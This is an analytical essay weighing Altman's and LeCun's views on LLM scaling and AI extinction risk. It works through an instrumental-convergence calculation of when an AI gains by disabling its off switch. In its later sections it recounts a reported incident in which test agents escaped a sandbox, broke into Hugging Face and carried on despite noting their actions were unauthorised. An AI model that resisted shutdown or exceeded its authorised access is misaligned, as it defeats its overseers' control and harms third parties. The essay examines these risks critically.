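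At Stanford in 2026, Altman responded directly to LeCun and other critics. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he said that some people tie their identity to a position and cannot let it go when the data prove them wrong. Betting against further scaling now seemed "quite misguided" to him. His main evidence was that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture mathematicians had long failed to resolve, which he took as a clear sign that LLMs could produce new knowledge.

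He also conceded that world models mattered for things like robotics, and that LLMs "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that require a lot of judgment. The second concession weakens his 2025 claim more, because AGI might not require physical skills such as loading a dishwasher, but it would require the ability to run a long project with good judgment.

### The evidence from 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the central open problems in theoretical computer science. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. OpenAI also released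 a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

This result is a very clear counterexample to the compounding-error argument. A proof fails if a single necessary step fails. With an error rate of e = 0.01 per token and no correction of errors, an LLM would write a correct proof of 50,000 tokens about once in 10^218 attempts. The result also counts heavily against LeCun's view, reported by Tech Times, that LLMs cannot truly reason or plan, because finding a new construction for a famous problem takes more than repeating familiar text.

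Success in mathematics is much weaker evidence of how a system would perform in the physical world. Mathematics consists of discrete symbols, and a program like Lean can identify exactly where a proof fails. A robot that drops a glass has no such program to check its actions, and it can't go back and try the step again.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published in November 2026 by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, bears more directly on LeCun's argument about the physical world. The firm gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. In April LeCun had told an audience at Brown that systems which manipulate language were "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". Astra's results show that this claim is too strong, but the model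 still failed in 39 episodes, and simulators leave out much of the noise and variety that LeCun thinks make the real world hard.

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun told a conference in Paris in July 2026 that LLMs are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but will not lead to real intelligence. He argued that their achievements come from the wrong kind of data, because most of what a machine would have to learn about the world does not arrive as discrete symbols. As he has for years, he said that no robot copes with the physical world as well as a house cat, and that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, while companies developing self-driving cars have needed enormous amounts of driving data.

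The cat is still a good example, but the car has become a weaker one because driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, although they needed far more than twenty hours of practice. Both examples concern physical skill and how quickly an animal or a person learns it. They would count against a claim that an AI can match every human ability, but they don't show that LLMs will fail at law, programming or scientific theory.

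### What LeCun is claiming

LeCun's remarks in Paris and in the debate with Brown make plain that he doesn't think LLMs are useless, though people often take him to be saying so.

LeCun holds that LLMs alone will not reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. In an MIT Technology Review interview quoted by Tech Times, he called the belief that scaling would get there an "illusion, or delusion". If he means models that only predict text, Altman agreed with him in 2023, and the industry has since moved on to models that also learn by reinforcement, use tools and check their work.

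The remaining disagreement is therefore about whole systems built around an LLM, and LeCun is less definite about these. He dismisses the industry's general approach, and he said at Brown that an agent unable to predict the consequences of its actions "might be dangerous", though he thinks current LLMs don't threaten human survival because they can't plan. But he said that "almost none" of such agents could make these predictions "at the moment", which leaves open the possibility that one could. The V-JEPA 2 project itself connected its video encoder to an LLM to answer questions about videos, and Assran and colleagues suggested doing something similar so that people could give robots goals in words. LeCun's position is best read as a claim that any system without a good world model will fall short, whether or not it contains an LLM.

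Altman could accept that and still expect to be proved right, if LLM-based systems can learn a good enough world model from images, simulations and practice. The humanoid test gives him some reason to think they can. LeCun expects the world model to need a different architecture, and he doesn't claim to be close. At Brown he said that within five years researchers might, "at the very best", be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

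## Whether advanced AI could cause human extinction

LeCun is calm about human extinction partly because of his doubts about LLMs. He thinks the machines people fear don't exist and that nobody yet knows how to build them. But he also expects researchers to build human-level AI one day, and he thinks it will be safe. Before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman was warning that such machines could kill everyone, and he has been trying to build them since. LeCun makes a good case that an intelligent machine need not seek power. He argues less convincingly that engineers will keep one under control, and an accident at OpenAI in July 2026 weakens his argument more than he admits.

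### Altman's warnings from 2015 to 2026

In a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He also once said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime, a remark Shin (2023) took to be at least partly a joke.

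In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman said that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us", as Bove (2023) reported in Fortune. He said in the same interview that he did not imagine an AI waking up and deciding to be evil, and that he could picture accidental misuse much more clearly.

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after his Senate testimony, Altman signed the Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement, written by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio also signed, but LeCun did not. The statement gave no probability and proposed no policy, so people with very different fears could sign it.

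Altman sounded more cheerful in 2025. In June he wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human ability in nearly every field, and he focused on cheap robots and lost jobs (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Superintelligence Predictions Include 'Whole Classes of Jobs' Will Disappear*). His emphasis had changed, but he did not withdraw his earlier warnings. TechRadar reported that by August 2026 he was again talking about AI escaping human control. In November he told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and that handing it over would be a "terrible idea" (EconoTimes, 2026, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*).

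### The limits Altman proposed in November 2026

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that shares its makers' aims, if it was far beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026) quotes this passage in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

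To measure progress they suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's scores. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the latest models score below 0.8. True perplexity can't fall below 1, so these figures must use a related scale.

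OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". LeCun would reject this, since he denies that predicting text well amounts to intelligence. Even if he is wrong, a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a far more capable agent, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. Pachocki also asked for "other measurements", and how well the limits worked would depend heavily on what those were.

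Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the threshold should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is roughly true of the proposal as it stands. The monitoring test could still become a real limit if models grew harder to monitor and someone other than the company training them decided when monitoring had failed.

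Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it comic that the head of one of the largest AI companies worried about the pace of progress as if he could do nothing about it. Altman and Brockman answered that a cautious company that slows down alone falls behind. They said OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

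### Are the machines too limited, or the fears misplaced?

LeCun opposes slowing AI development. In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present systems are not smart enough to control humanity, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that, outside mathematics and software development, these systems mostly reproduce existing human knowledge.

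Those exceptions are large because banks, hospitals, power grids and AI research all run on software. A system that is very good at programming could both attack the infrastructure people depend on and help build its own successor. Altman's warnings are about superintelligence, so although it is still hard to see how today's models could kill everyone, their weakness shows only that the danger has not arrived yet.

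LeCun added in Seoul that AI advances gradually, in one field after another, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take over. Gradual progress would help a great deal if each generation of models failed in small, visible ways and developers fixed the causes before training the next, but much less if they missed the failures or ignored them because a competitor was close behind.

LeCun's best argument is about motives. He told Lex Fridman in 2024 that intelligence does not make a system want to take over, and that even among humans the smartest are not usually the ones who seek to dominate. He thinks the drive for dominance evolved in social species such as chimpanzees and humans, and that a machine would have it only if someone built it in. This is a good reply to people who imagine an AI that wants power. Altman could agree with all of it, since he had dismissed the idea of an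 AI deciding to be evil.

The more serious worry needs no such drive. Suppose that a system values only finishing its task. It will succeed with probability p if people leave it running, but there is a probability q that they will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is then (1 − q)p. If it can disable the switch at a cost of c in lost chance of success, its chance becomes p − c, so disabling the switch is the better plan whenever

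qp > c

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the system does better by disabling the switch as long as doing so lowers its chance of completing the task by less than nine percentage points. The calculation contains no term for power or survival. The system avoids being stopped because it couldn't then complete the task, and for similar reasons it may gather money, computing power or access to other machines. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would find the same means useful.

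The calculation assumes a system that plans ahead, has information about the switch and has no objective except the task. Its designers could try to give it another objective, such as avoiding a large penalty for interfering with the switch, and LeCun proposes much the same.

### Guardrails and jet engines

LeCun calls his design objective-driven AI. In simplified form, a machine with a world model would choose actions a to minimise

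C(ŝ) + G₁(ŝ) + … + Gₖ(ŝ)

where ŝ is the predicted outcome, C measures how far that outcome is from completing the task, and each G is a guardrail, a built-in penalty for something such as injuring a person. An LLM learns its behaviour from examples and rewards, and a clever prompt may get round what it has learned. LeCun's machine would weigh the guardrails every time it planned, whatever anyone asked it to do.

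Nautilus published a common objection, that a superintelligent AI could reprogram itself or persuade people to reprogram it, much as humans learned to care about more than their own families and tribes. LeCun's design partly addresses this, because the machine would check every action against its guardrails and would reject removing one if the guardrails covered that case. The comparison with humans is also loose, because evolution never gave people an explicit objective to plan by.

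The harder problem is writing the guardrails. A robot can't measure "injury to a person" directly, so engineers would have to train a network to estimate it, and that network would make mistakes. A planner that searches through millions of possible actions will tend to select ones whose harm the network underestimates, because those actions score best. The guardrails also apply only to predicted outcomes, and the predictions of LeCun's own robot system became less accurate further into the future. If the system were released openly, anyone with the code and weights could delete the guardrail terms.

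LeCun expects engineers to solve such problems as they did with jet engines, which became very reliable through years of testing and refinement. In Seoul he said that with proper safety standards, AI development would be safer than building jets. The comparison is a useful response to the idea that researchers must have a complete theory of safe AI before they build anything. But engineers learned much of what they know about aircraft by investigating crashes, and nobody would be left to investigate an accident that killed everyone. An advanced AI might also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which a jet engine can't do.

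Aviation also has binding standards and regulators who can ground an aircraft. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* accepts that a controlled superintelligence may be possible in theory if developers take extreme care, use mathematically verified software and increase capabilities slowly. It argues, however, that this would need "a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices". LeCun could agree that this is how to build a safe machine, but he would have to explain why companies racing one another would choose to do it.

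### If LLMs turn out to be enough

If Altman is right and systems built around LLMs reach AGI, LeCun's argument that present methods are too limited to be dangerous fails. His case for guardrails also becomes much weaker, because an LLM does not plan by minimising an objective function that engineers wrote. He said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, but an agent also takes actions, and training has to cover situations that nobody thought of.

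Instrumental convergence and the argument about motives would both still hold, since neither depends on how anyone builds the machine. The comparison with jet engines would hold too, although engineers would have much less time for refinement than LeCun expects.

If LeCun is right about LLMs, the danger comes later but may more closely resemble the one in the calculation about the switch. A model that only continues text has no fixed goal to protect, whereas the machine he wants to build would have explicit objectives and be good at predicting what would prevent it from achieving them. His research programme would therefore make reliable guardrails more important.

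### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In an interview published on 1 October, LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about this and other recent incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes and called the incidents "totally preventable". He said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, but gave no probability.

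A good deal of evidence supports his view of the design. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that one of its teams had seen some of the forbidden behaviour in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also found significant gaps in the company's monitoring and governance.

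But OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, CyberScoop reported. The company said the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and that no human had directed them. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions were arguably unauthorised or outside the scope of the test, but continued. They rarely gave up, even though no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, which may have made the agents more likely to cheat in the test.

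LeCun's claim that the agents did what they were asked is therefore true only in a narrow sense. They pursued the success their training had rewarded, using means that the people running the test did not want. LeCun presents this behavior as reassuring, but it is what worries people about advanced AI. The incident supports his view that a machine need not want to dominate, but it also shows that a machine can do harm without wanting to dominate.

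His claim that better engineering would have prevented the break-in is a reasonable answer, at least for agents of this ability. The agents were also a long way from threatening humanity. They got in one another's way, their break-in did not improve their test scores, and OpenAI was able to shut the tests down. But a sandbox has to hold against each new model, and the next one may be better at finding the holes. OpenAI announced stricter isolation in August, and its September pause came after an agent had escaped from a training sandbox. That one of the richest AI companies in the world has had this much trouble suggests that preventing such escapes is not simple.

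### Whether the warnings do harm

LeCun told Forlini that Altman and Amodei's warnings that AI could kill everyone were "incredibly destructive for everybody", including a public that was "scared shitless". He also called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, made a similar complaint that month in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). He didn't mind people discussing superintelligence as science fiction, but thought such talk was "very, very harmful" once it dominated discussion of AI.

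Forlini noted reports that staff at leading AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. But a warning can be accurate even if it frightens people, and if Altman believes what he wrote in 2015, building the technology without warning people would be worse than frightening them.

The complaint is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's accusation in 2023 that executives were using fear to capture regulation, because a warning that damages the whole industry is an odd way to seek a commercial advantage. Both could be true if the executives misjudged how the public would react, or if they cared more about winning over regulators than about reassuring customers.
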